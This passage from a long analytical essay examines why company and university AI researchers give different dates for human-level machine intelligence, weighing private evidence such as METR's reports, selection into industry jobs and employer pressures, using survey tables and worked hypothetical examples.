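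The same record shows that private evidence can also point toward slower progress. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. An OpenAI researcher who relied on perplexity in late 2025 would have had reason to forecast a later date than an outsider impressed by the company's products.

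That researcher would also have been misled because the loss leaves out the second stage of training, in which reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The recent fall in the loss may be misleading in the opposite direction. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR, in a research note of December 5, discussed why OpenAI's loss data break from their earlier trend while two broader capability indexes do not. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use longer outputs. A researcher who took the sevenfold change at face value could therefore expect HLMI much too soon.

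Outsiders may have been able to guess the main cause of the break in any case. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, argues that public information is enough to explain most of it. It was widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. On this account, the steep fall reflects a company catching up, much of it through ordinary human research. gw does not claim that this is definitely true, only that any other explanation has to be more convincing.

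### Whether outside forecasters moved

If private evidence explains the gap, outsiders who see that evidence should move toward the insiders' forecasts. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the AI 2027 scenario, is the clearest case because it published three updates to its forecasts in 2026.

The first, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), relied mainly on tests of released models. The second was *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The third, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), came out five days after METR's report and names that report as the biggest reason for the change.

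| Update | Main new evidence | Change in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | METR's coding tests, including newly released models | Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that companies would choose over all their human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Programmers' speed-up from AI, and company revenue | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | METR's report on Anthropic | "Superhuman AI researcher" moved from, at the earliest, even odds before 2029 to likely in 2027 |

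In this forecast, a superhuman AI researcher is roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up AI. From METR's figures, the forecasters calculated a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone (80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's 1.9 is about 0.7). Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. When they kept only the model runs that matched this speed-up, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

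The November change fits the prediction well. The authors had barely changed their forecasts in August, then changed them substantially because of a summary of one company's private data. But public evidence also shifted Kokotajlo's forecast by more than a year in April. Released models can evidently change forecasts too, so a university researcher who follows them closely need not fall far behind.

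These forecasters are also a poor stand-in for university researchers. They follow the laboratories full-time, already expected early arrival, and include Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Other people who watch the laboratories closely were surprised as well. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted report, thought it pointed to much earlier dates than most external researchers had projected. Testing the prediction would require showing the same evidence to ordinary conference authors in both sectors and asking for their dates before and after.

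Mowshowitz made only minor changes, because company staff had been warning for some time that their private information pointed to early arrival. Outsiders could have treated those warnings as evidence even without seeing the data. If they had fully trusted company researchers' honesty and judgment, METR's report would have had little gap left to close. A gap can therefore last only if outsiders both see less than company researchers and doubt what those researchers say, for instance because the researchers may have financial motives.

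### Disagreement inside the companies

If private evidence clearly pointed to rapid acceleration, the frontier laboratories would probably agree about it. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt (2026) reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind attributed its latest model's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment.

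A month later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to take a different position. In an interview that The News International (2026) covered in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, he called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Both statements can be true if AI had become important to DeepMind's work without yet raising its overall pace, or if things changed between October and November. They could also reflect different judgments of the same evidence.

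Someone who holds the view can reply that each laboratory sees mainly its own data. Anthropic's researchers should then expect HLMI sooner than DeepMind's, and averaging all frontier laboratories would hide the difference. METR's figures are consistent with this, since the 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic fell to 1.4-fold when METR included models from all developers. But METR says the drop could also have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

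The reply fits DeepMind's own leaders less well. In the same month as the company's report, its co-founder Demis Hassabis said "I'm updating nearer and nearer", and The Free Press Journal (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reported that he expected artificial general intelligence within two to three years. He defines this as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. On November 25 another co-founder, Shane Legg, gave "Minimal AGI" a better than even chance of arriving before 2028, provisionally 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). The company had just reported no significant speed-up from AI, so either these forecasts rest on other private evidence or private evidence is not the main reason for them.

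Neither forecast can be compared with the surveys as an industry estimate, because both come from leaders of a single company who chose to speak publicly, and neither uses the definition of HLMI. The forecasts don't show what a typical DeepMind researcher expects, let alone a typical company researcher.

### What capability data leave out

Researchers' impressions of their own speed-up are the least reliable of the three kinds of private evidence. In a randomized trial by METR (2025), software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed that the tools made them faster. The tools dated from early 2025 and have improved greatly since, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a survey of staff about their use of AI provided little evidence about risk, partly because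 such answers are hard to calibrate. Test scores avoid this problem, which is one reason METR's later assessment is stronger evidence than insiders' accounts of their own work.

A company researcher who knows next year's benchmark scores may know no more than a professor does about how hospitals or courts will use AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organizational change will determine the pace of AI's effects. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks.

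Their point about organizations has little bearing on the date of HLMI, which depends on feasibility, not adoption. A respondent who expects slow adoption should still give an early date if they expect the capability to exist early.

Their point about open-ended tasks matters much more, because HLMI covers every task. METR's twofold figure applies to well-specified tasks, and METR itself considers the link to broader real-world capability uncertain. OpenAI's loss record measures how well models predict code. Neither is much evidence of how well AI could care for a patient or repair a roof, and a university roboticist may know more about the obstacles to such work than someone who trains language models.

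People who expect early arrival answer that AI does not have to master those tasks directly. Once it can do AI research without human help, it could work on robotics and open-ended judgment much faster than people can. The private evidence is relevant to that step because it concerns how far AI research has already been automated. In its November 2026 assessment, METR reported that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might.

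## The view that people who expect it soon go to work for companies

Company researchers may expect human-level AI sooner because people who already expected it soon were more likely to join companies. Someone who thinks it is ten years away has a strong reason to work for a company that is trying to build it, while someone who thinks it is a century away may see the same post as an ordinary software job. Employers may add to the effect, because laboratories trying to build human-level AI will tend to prefer applicants who think it is achievable. This selection into industry could produce a gap between industry and academic forecasts even if nobody's forecast ever changed, whereas the private-evidence explanation requires researchers to have changed their forecasts after joining.

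In an answer on the Effective Altruism Forum thread *what are the best arguments that agi is on the horizon*, one writer said that staff at OpenAI and DeepMind seemed especially confident that transformative AI would come soon, even compared with other AI experts. But the writer warned that the people most confident of this are also the most likely to choose to work there.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* explains that a person's forecast depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on other things, such as general optimism. If optimists are more likely to enter a field, its experts will give earlier dates than equally well-informed people chosen at random. *The Paradox of Expert Opinion*, a LessWrong post, argues that this sorting doesn't require optimism, because perfectly rational people with the same values will still choose different fields if they have seen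 different evidence beforehand. Each company researcher's forecast could therefore be reasonable even if the group's average is unrepresentative.

### Splitting the gap in two

The sector gap has two parts. Let U be the average date that university researchers give, J₁ the average date that company researchers give, and J₀ the date those same company researchers would have given if they had stayed at universities. Then

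U − J₁ = (J₀ − J₁) + (U − J₀)

The left side is the sector gap. The first term on the right is the employment effect on those who joined, which is positive if working at a company makes their forecasts earlier. The second term is the difference that would exist without the jobs. Nobody can observe J₀ directly, but the forecasts people gave shortly before joining are a good estimate of it, so the second term is roughly the difference that existed before they joined.

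The employment effect includes every way that working at a company changes a researcher's forecast, from seeing unreleased models to absorbing colleagues' opinions, so even a perfect estimate of it wouldn't show whether company researchers had learned something true.

A hypothetical cohort of 100 young researchers shows how large the second term can be. Half expect HLMI in 10 years and half in 30. Companies hire 40% of those who expect it in 10 years and 20% of the rest.

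| | Expect HLMI in 10 years | Expect HLMI in 30 years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cohort | 50 | 50 | 20 years |
| Join companies | 20 | 10 | 16.7 years |
| Stay at universities | 30 | 40 | 21.4 years |

Company researchers expect HLMI 4.8 years sooner than university researchers, even though working for a company doesn't change anyone's forecast. If it also made every joiner's forecast two years earlier, the gap would be 6.8 years. A survey taken after people had joined would measure only the total gap.

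The gap can also widen while company researchers' average forecast stays the same. Suppose companies double their hiring, to 80% of the early half and 40% of the late half. Company researchers still average 16.7 years, because the mix of people joining is the same. But only 10 early forecasters and 30 late ones remain at universities, so the university average rises to 25 years and the gap grows to 8.3 years.

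Hiring on that scale is realistic. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked publication records to US Census data on 42,000 AI researchers and found that 68% worked in industry by 2019, up from 48% in 2001. AI Impacts reasoned that selection should mostly bias the group that people select into, because that group is usually smaller. If most researchers now work for companies, the average forecast from universities may be more skewed than the average from companies.

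Sorting between sectors does not change the overall average. The whole cohort averages 20 years in both versions of the example. A survey that sampled each sector in proportion to its size would therefore get the same average individual forecast however strongly people sorted themselves, whereas an employment effect would change it.

### When selection runs the other way

People also take company jobs for reasons unrelated to HLMI, such as pay. Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who moved permanently to industry earned 63% more than similar people who changed jobs within academia. In 2021, the best-paid 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $1.94 million a year, compared with $392,000 for their academic counterparts, in 2015 dollars.

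A 63% raise is attractive whether HLMI is 10 or 30 years away. If pay were the only motive and both halves of the cohort joined at the same rate, there would be no gap. Pay might still attract people slightly more if they expect HLMI soon, since someone who expects machines to do all paid work within ten years has less reason to wait for tenure.

The gap could reverse if researchers who doubt that HLMI is near prefer to build products that work today, since companies offer more of that work than universities do. Swapping the two hiring rates in the example gives a company average of 23.3 years and a university average of 18.6, so company researchers would expect HLMI 4.8 years later than university researchers would. Fear could have a similar effect, because people who expect HLMI soon and think it will be a disaster may refuse to help build it.

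Different companies may also attract different people. Suppose 12 of the 100 researchers join frontier laboratories, ten of them from the early half, and 18 join other companies, five of them from the early half. The laboratory staff's forecasts average 13.3 years and the other company researchers' average 24.4. Together the two groups average 20 years, as do the 70 researchers who stay at universities. A survey with a single industry category would show no gap between industry and universities, even though selection had made the laboratory staff's average forecast almost seven years shorter than the university researchers'.

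Akcigit and colleagues found that most of the growth in moves came from young researchers joining firms with at least 1,000 employees and at least 20 years of history. This group excludes laboratories as young as OpenAI but includes some companies that do frontier research. The earnings data end in 2021, before ChatGPT, so they provide little evidence about people who have joined frontier laboratories since.

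### Forecasts by research community

Several surveys have found that people who work directly on human-level AI expect it sooner than other AI researchers do. The best known, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), polled four groups in 2012 and 2013. It defined HLMI as a machine "that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...", a weaker standard than ESPAI's. One group had attended two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a branch of the field that aims at general rather than specialized systems.

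| Group | Replies | Median 10% date | Median 50% date | Median 90% date | Mean 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conference participants | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 2073 |
| Philosophy and Theory of AI conference participants | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 2092 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 2097 |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 2072 |

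The AGI group's median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was eight to ten years earlier than the other groups'. The difference is less clear on other measures. The Greek group gave the earliest date for a 10% chance, and the most cited authors' mean date for a 50% chance was a year earlier than the AGI group's. A few very late answers can shift a mean considerably, so the median is the better guide to a typical respondent, but the two communities overlapped a great deal.

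They differed more on what would happen after HLMI. The median AGI participant gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within 30 years of HLMI, compared with 50% for the median highly cited author.

The AGI group also supplied 42% of the replies, and its median of 2040 was the same as the median for all respondents. The most cited authors' median was 2050. In a 2016 review of AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization, Luke Muehlhauser considered these authors the only group in any survey up to then that was made up of AI scientists, chosen by an objective criterion and not dominated by enthusiasts.

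Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, suspected that the AGI participants had skewed the result toward earlier dates. He wrote that such researchers might be expected to be "predisposed to the early arrival of HLMI", and noted that they had also been the most eager to reply. In early 2017 he surveyed 200 authors from two general AI conferences and 101 robotics experts, using the same definition. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 among the AI authors and 2065 among the robotics experts.

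Walsh's AI authors gave a date 21 years later than the AGI group did, but research interest can't account for the whole gap. The most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey were not AGI specialists either, and they said 2050, 11 years before the date from Walsh's AI authors. The two surveys were about four years apart and offered different answer choices. Müller and Bostrom let people pick any year up to 5000, while Walsh offered six years from 2025 to 2100, plus "after 2100" and "never".

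Walsh also surveyed 548 readers of a news article about a poker-playing program, and their median date was 2039. This fits poorly with the idea that optimists become AI researchers, since the non-experts' date was more than 20 years earlier than the experts'. AI Impacts had found the opposite in a collection of public predictions, where AI researchers gave earlier dates than people outside the field, but its group of outsiders was very small. Walsh's readers were also self-selected, since they had chosen to open an article about AI and answer questions on it.

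Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, used the same collection of predictions to compare AGI researchers more directly with the rest of the field. The two groups' medians were 18 years apart, and about 85% of AGI researchers expected human-level AI sooner than the median AI researcher did. She considered three explanations: AGI researchers might underestimate how long their own project will take, they might be close enough to the work to see something others can't, or people who already expected early arrival might have chosen the subfield. She found it hard to imagine that this kind of selection played no part.

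Grace tried to distinguish the explanations by the distribution of the forecasts. If AGI researchers were underestimating how long their own project would take, their predicted waits should look like everyone else's, shortened by some fraction. If selection explained the difference, their forecasts should resemble the early part of the wider field's. If expertise explained it, their forecasts should exclude certain dates or span a narrower range. All three patterns fitted the data roughly equally well. The predictions were public statements, and people who volunteer a prediction tend to give earlier dates than survey respondents.

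The 2018 conference survey avoids that last problem. Gruetzemacher and colleagues compared 45 attendees of HLAI, a conference on human-level AI, with 119 attendees of ICML and IJCAI, controlling for job role, region and gender. The HLAI attendees expected systems able to do 90% or 99% of paid human tasks to arrive in about half the time the others expected (46% to 54% less, if the regression uses natural logarithms). The dates by which they gave a 10% and a 90% chance of arrival were also closer together.

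People's job roles predicted almost nothing about their forecasts for the same systems. For a single broad system able to do 99% of tasks, estimated waits differed by less than 1% between people classed as academics and people classed as researchers. These roles don't separate industry from academia, but a person's choice of conference predicted their forecast far better than their job title did.

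All of these results concern researchers' interests, not their employers. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents for their home discipline but not their employer, Walsh chose his experts by where they had published or by their standing in robotics, and Grace grouped respondents by field. An AGI enthusiast could work at a university and a skeptic at Google, and OpenAI did not yet exist when the AGI conferences met in 2012.

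Since then, the researchers most interested in human-level AI may have begun to gather at particular companies, because several of the largest laboratories now explicitly aim to build it. A student who would once have gone to an AGI conference may now apply to one of them. If so, the older surveys suggest that the people most drawn to these laboratories expect human-level AI perhaps 10 to 20 years earlier than the wider field does, even before they start work there. That range does not apply to all company researchers, since most of them work on something else.

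### Who leaves universities for companies

Studies of the AI "brain drain", the movement of researchers from universities to companies, have much better data on careers than the forecasting surveys do. In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) traced researchers' employers through the affiliations on about 786,000 AI papers, then estimated each academic's chance of moving to industry in a given year. Academics were more likely to move if they worked on deep learning (many-layered neural networks) or if their papers had more citations.

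Jurowetzki and colleagues describe three reasons researchers move to companies. Some prefer working there, some need data and computing power that universities lack, and some are recruited because companies want their work. The finding on deep learning fits all three. It would also fit the view that people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join companies, if deep learning researchers were more confident of such progress, but publication records can't be used to check this. Jurowetzki and colleagues also lacked salary data, which they acknowledged made it hard to separate personal preference from the need for resources.

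*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, a later study of publication data, found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to leave. The essay *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* cites a model, based on nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations.

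Neither citations nor years in the field had a significant effect on forecasts in ESPAI's 2023 round, so these traits are unlikely to produce a gap between industry and academic forecasts by themselves. Companies could recruit many young, highly cited researchers and still have a typical range of forecasts.

Place of education is the one trait that might matter. Akcigit and colleagues found that US-born researchers' share of the industry workforce fell by 5.5 percentage points, almost entirely because of a rise in researchers from China and India. In ESPAI, people with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than others. If their share were ten percentage points higher in companies than in universities, that alone would create a gap of about 1.1 years between the sectors. But when Zhang and colleagues added region and other characteristics to the 2019 regression, the estimated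 gap between academics and company researchers grew, so region doesn't seem to have caused it.

Researchers' career moves are easier to measure than their motives. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, followed about 150,000 computer scientists. Between 2005 and 2020, the share of new PhDs working in academia three years after graduating fell from about 61% to 47%, while the share working at six large technology companies rose from 5% to 11%.

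To find out whether those companies hire people because of their publications, they studied about 18,000 first-time submitters to ICLR, a leading AI conference. ICLR publishes referees' scores for both accepted and rejected papers, so they could compare authors whose papers received similar scores. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six companies by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers. The companies evidently recruit people with proven research ability, but this doesn't show whether they also favor people who expect HLMI soon.

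Two other lines of work come up often in this literature. Gofman and Jin found that when technology companies hire AI professors, the students they leave behind go on to found fewer start-ups. Roach and Sauermann studied what scientists want from a career, including their "taste for science", which roughly means a liking for open, curiosity-driven research. Jurowetzki and colleagues draw on this idea to suggest that people with less of that taste may choose fields that lead to industry.

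Roach and Sauermann's approach is the closest to what the selection view requires, because it concerns attitudes that people bring to the job market. But a taste for science doesn't show when someone expects HLMI, and a doctoral student who loves open research might expect it in 2035 or in 2100. None of these studies reports when the people who moved had expected human-level AI before they moved, so none can be used to measure the difference that existed before they joined.

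### What a test needs

A direct test would ask researchers for their forecasts while they were still at universities, then ask again after some of them had joined companies. Those who stayed would show how forecasts changed for everyone. Suppose the two groups gave these average 50% dates:

| | Asked in 2027 | Asked in 2030 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined a company in between | 2044 | 2037 | 7 years earlier |
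| Stayed at a university | 2049 | 2045 | 4 years earlier |
| Sector gap | 5 years | 8 years | 3 years wider |

In 2027, the joiners already expected HLMI five years sooner than the stayers did, and this part of the gap is due to selection. By 2030, news about AI had moved the stayers' date four years earlier, and it would presumably have done the same for the joiners. The joiners' date moved seven years earlier, and the extra three years are the estimated effect of employment. Added to the original five, they make up the eight-year gap in 2030. If selection explained the whole gap, both groups' dates would have moved by the same amount.

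The estimate is valid only if the joiners' forecasts would have changed as the stayers' did had they not taken the job, and that could easily be false. A student might answer in 2027, become convinced in 2028 that HLMI is near, and join a laboratory in 2029 for that reason. The test would count the change as an effect of the job, although it caused the move. Publication records show that people can change before a move. Miserocchi and colleagues found that future employees of the large technology companies were already publishing more, especially on AI, before they left. Asking for forecasts every few months would show whether the change came before the job offer.

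The only data of roughly this kind come from 49 people whose 2016 and 2019 forecasts Zhang and colleagues matched. The published analysis does not separate people who changed sector from those who stayed, and a group this small probably includes too few who changed to be useful.

The ICLR comparison suggests a survey design that wouldn't need a forecast from before the move. Acceptance depends partly on luck and pushes some people into industry, so a survey could compare the later forecasts of narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected authors. But acceptance changes the employer of only about 5 authors in 100. If working at a company shortened a person's expected wait for human-level AI by 20%, the average waits of the two groups would differ by only about 1%. With forecasts as varied as those in the 2019 survey, an 80% chance of detecting that difference would require roughly 360,000 respondents.

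Asking the same people for forecasts more than once would require far fewer respondents. If changes in people's forecasts varied about as much as the forecasts themselves did in 2019, around 450 people who move to industry and 450 who stay in academia would be enough to detect the same effect. Doctoral students near graduation would be the best people to ask, since about half of them will soon leave academia. According to Akcigit and colleagues, researchers who move to industry publish 65% fewer papers a year, so many would disappear from conference author lists. The survey would therefore have to keep their personal contact details.

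The 2023 ESPAI responses could serve as the first round, if the team can still reach the respondents. About 1,700 of them answered the HLMI question. Zhang and colleagues got a 24% response rate when they recontacted the 2016 respondents. At that rate, about 410 would answer again, and only some of those will have moved from a university to a company.

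## The view that the job shapes the forecast

If a follow-up survey found that researchers' forecasts moved earlier after they joined companies, the new job might have given them better evidence. It could also have changed what they believed about HLMI, or what they were willing to say about it, without teaching them anything. Money, pride and colleagues' opinions could make company researchers' forecasts too early, and similar pressures at universities could make academics' forecasts too late.

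Academics sometimes make the financial argument in public. Fortune (2025) reported that some of them see companies' claims about AGI as a strategy to capture attention. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, said that businesses had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". A company researcher could reply that professors also have careers to protect.

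### Pressures at companies

The value of a frontier laboratory depends heavily on what investors expect its future models to do. Employees who own shares and executives who need money for computing power both benefit when investors believe that HLMI is near, which gives them a motive to state early dates in public. This motive shouldn't directly affect answers to a confidential survey, because no investor will see an individual's answers. Pay can influence those answers only if financial interest leads people to believe that HLMI is near.

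Wanting to do important work could have the same effect as a financial incentive. An engineer who spends every weekend on a model may prefer to see it as a step toward the most important invention in history rather than as a slightly better chatbot. A professor who works on general-purpose systems may feel this pressure too.

Colleagues' influence on forecasts is more complicated. If everyone in a laboratory moves halfway toward its average forecast, their forecasts become more alike but the average stays the same. The average changes only if some people adjust more than others. For example, if 80 established staff expect HLMI in 10 years and 20 newcomers expect it in 20, the average is 12 years. If the newcomers then move halfway toward the established staff and nobody else moves, the average falls to 11. Peer influence can therefore keep a laboratory's forecast early as staff come and go,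 but something else has to make it early first. At a company where most people doubt that HLMI is near, the same influence would make newcomers' forecasts later.

### Pressures at universities

An academic's career depends on the respect of other academics, who may judge a failed bold prediction more harshly than an overcautious one. If a professor predicts HLMI by 2030, colleagues will know by 2031 whether the prediction was wrong, but a professor who predicts 2070 will probably have retired before anyone can check. As with company shares, this concern about reputation should affect public statements more than confidential answers.

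Large models have also displaced methods that some academics spent decades developing. A researcher whose work assumes that these models lack something essential has a reason to expect them to stall. Fortune cited a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, as evidence that most academics expect this. More than three-quarters of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

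But The Decoder reports that only 67% of the 475 participants came from academia. If all 475 answered the question, at least about a quarter of the non-academics must have doubted scaling too, and all of them may have. The result therefore doesn't show that academics are more skeptical than company researchers. Yann LeCun shared these doubts while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which was investing heavily in large models. Doubts about scaling also don't imply a late date for AGI, since someone who thinks it needs a new method may expect that method within five years.

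Most academics have little computing power, which gives them a reason to work on ideas that don't need much of it, and perhaps to believe that such ideas matter more. That would tend to make their forecasts later. The shortage could also make their forecasts earlier, if academics who want public money for computers stress how soon HLMI may arrive. People who can't train large models also see less of what those models can do, so it is hard to separate the effect of these incentives from the effect of lacking private evidence.

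| Pressure | Who feels it most | Expected effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Shares and investment | Staff at frontier laboratories and AI start-ups | Earlier, especially in public |
| Wish for one's work to matter | Anyone building general AI | Earlier |
| Colleagues' opinions | Newcomers to any workplace | Closer to the established view |
| Cost of failed bold claims | Academics | Later, especially in public |
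| Displaced research | Academics whose methods compete with large models | Later |
| Little computing power | Most academics | Probably later |

Most of these pressures, at both companies and universities, would make the sector gap positive, so a positive gap can't show which group's forecasts are biased. If company researchers say 2040 and university researchers say 2050, either group could be right, or both could be wrong in opposite directions.

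Comparing people with different stakes and different access to private evidence would be more informative. A laboratory's sales staff, for example, may own shares but never see a training run. If they forecast HLMI as early as the laboratory's researchers do, private evidence is unlikely to be the main reason. Outside evaluators may see the results without owning any shares. METR's evaluators, who came to expect faster progress because of Anthropic's data, come close to this case.

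### Where employers have a stake in the answer

If jobs shape opinions, industry and academic researchers should disagree most on questions where one answer would suit a person's employer. Two surveys from 2024 included some such questions.

*Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025) contains the first results of a survey by a team at University College London (UCL), and *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller analysis by sector. The team invited 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers and analyzed 4,260 responses. Of these, 77% came from people at universities or research organizations, and 23% from people at companies or in the public sector. The published response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but only about 5.3% of those invited finished it.

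The survey asked whether AI companies should be free to train their models on any public text and images. Requiring the creators' permission would be expensive for companies that train large models, so if self-interest shaped researchers' answers, the two groups should differ clearly. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 47% of academics and 43% of industry researchers thought companies should need explicit permission, and they describe the difference as not significant. If about 700 of the respondents worked for companies, the margin of error on that difference would be about four points either way, so the true gap could be anywhere from zero to eight points.

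Press coverage made the split look larger. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reported that 25% of people in the AI industry would let companies train on any public data, compared with 20% of the British public, and that academics agreed with the public. But O'Donovan and colleagues report that one in four of all their respondents held this view, so Tech Brew may have applied the whole-sample figure to industry alone.

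Other answers did differ by sector, though not always in the employer's favor. Company researchers were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, a view that suits their employers. Almost none of them named environmental damage as their biggest worry, compared with 2% of researchers at universities and research organizations. But company researchers were also more likely to name hype (7% compared with 4%) and job losses (9% compared with 7%). People protecting their employer's image would be unlikely to name either.

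The result on hype also has some bearing on timing. Among all respondents, 10% of those who did not think AGI was inevitable named hype as their main worry, compared with 2% of those who did. If company researchers had been much more convinced that AGI was coming, they would probably have mentioned hype less often, but they mentioned it more often. This is only weak evidence, because people at companies may see more exaggerated marketing, and some answers coded as hype complained about exaggerated dangers.

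The survey's only direct question about AGI asked whether it was inevitable. Of all respondents, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. The question did not define AGI or give a date, and O’Donovan and colleagues do not report the answers by sector. In Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a member of the UCL team adds that about 3% of researchers in both industry and academia named existential risk as their greatest worry. Neither this result nor the matching ESPAI answers about extinction are evidence of when researchers expect AGI.

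### The largest difference concerns trust in companies

Pew Research Center (2025) found a much clearer division in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. It surveyed 1,013 U.S. residents who had written papers for or presented at 21 AI-related conferences in 2023 or 2024. Of these, 66% (about 670 people) worked at colleges or universities and 21% (about 210) at private companies.

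| Answer | University experts | Company experts |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 39% |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 56% | 48% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 55% | 63% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 45% | 54% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 75% | 80% |

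Chance alone could easily produce differences of seven or eight points between groups of this size, but the 21-point difference in confidence in companies is far larger. Company experts were also somewhat more confident in the government, so part of the difference may reflect a more trusting or optimistic outlook in general. But the difference was 13 points wider for companies than for the government, as one would expect if people tend to defend the kind of organization they work for.

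The difference could also come from selection, because people who distrust AI companies are less likely to join them, or from information, because employees know more about their company's safeguards than outsiders do. Pew Research Center's figures are good evidence that the sectors differ on a question that bears on their interests, but they don't show that the job caused the difference. Nearly four in ten company experts had little or no confidence in companies, so any pressure to defend one's employer is far from overwhelming.

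Pew Research Center asked how likely AI was to "think on its own" within the next 20 years, and 48% of the experts considered this unlikely. This was its closest question to when human-level AI would arrive, but it didn't publish the answers by sector. The two questions also differ, because a machine could think for itself in some sense without being able to do every job, and people might not agree that a machine able to do every job thinks.

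### Disagreeing about policy but not about timing

Suppose a future survey found that company and university researchers disagreed about regulation but gave the same date for HLMI. The simplest interpretation would be that researchers' jobs influence their views on how companies should behave, but not their technical forecasts. This is plausible because a rule on training data could affect a researcher's work next year, while privately expecting HLMI in 2050 instead of 2040 has no effect on the researcher. A government could then combine both sectors' forecasts while still being wary of company researchers' assurances about their own employers.

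Industry and academic researchers could give the same dates even if their jobs affect their forecasts. Seeing unreleased models might lead company researchers to forecast earlier dates, while seeing products fail every day might lead them to forecast later ones, and the two effects could cancel out. A company's interests may also conflict, because early dates attract investors, but a company that wants to avoid regulation may prefer officials to think that HLMI is far away.

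Self-interest would be a weaker explanation for the reverse pattern, in which the sectors agreed on regulation and trust in companies but were ten years apart on HLMI. It would be more natural to suppose that the sectors had different evidence, or that people had chosen their sector partly because of their expectations about AI. The published results don't yet establish either pattern. Pew Research Center's survey shows a difference on trust and the UCL survey shows little difference on training data, but neither reports timing by sector. The 2019 regression on timing is too imprecise to show that the sectors agree.

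### Researchers who left companies

If pay leads company researchers to predict earlier dates for human-level AI, their predictions should shift later after they leave, compared with those of similar colleagues who stay. Leavers would still know much of what they learned at the company, at least for a while, so this comparison could help separate the influence of pay from that of private evidence.

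Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at the AI Futures Project, has published more forecasts since leaving than almost anyone else. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) listed experience at OpenAI among the things that informed their scenario, *AI 2027*. When they published it in April 2025, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of programming alone was late 2029. His forecast had apparently moved later, as the pay explanation predicts.

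A simpler reason for the move, however, is that AI had progressed more slowly than the scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had been only about 65% as fast. At that pace, the scenario's leap from automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further. In July 2026, after more data came in, they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

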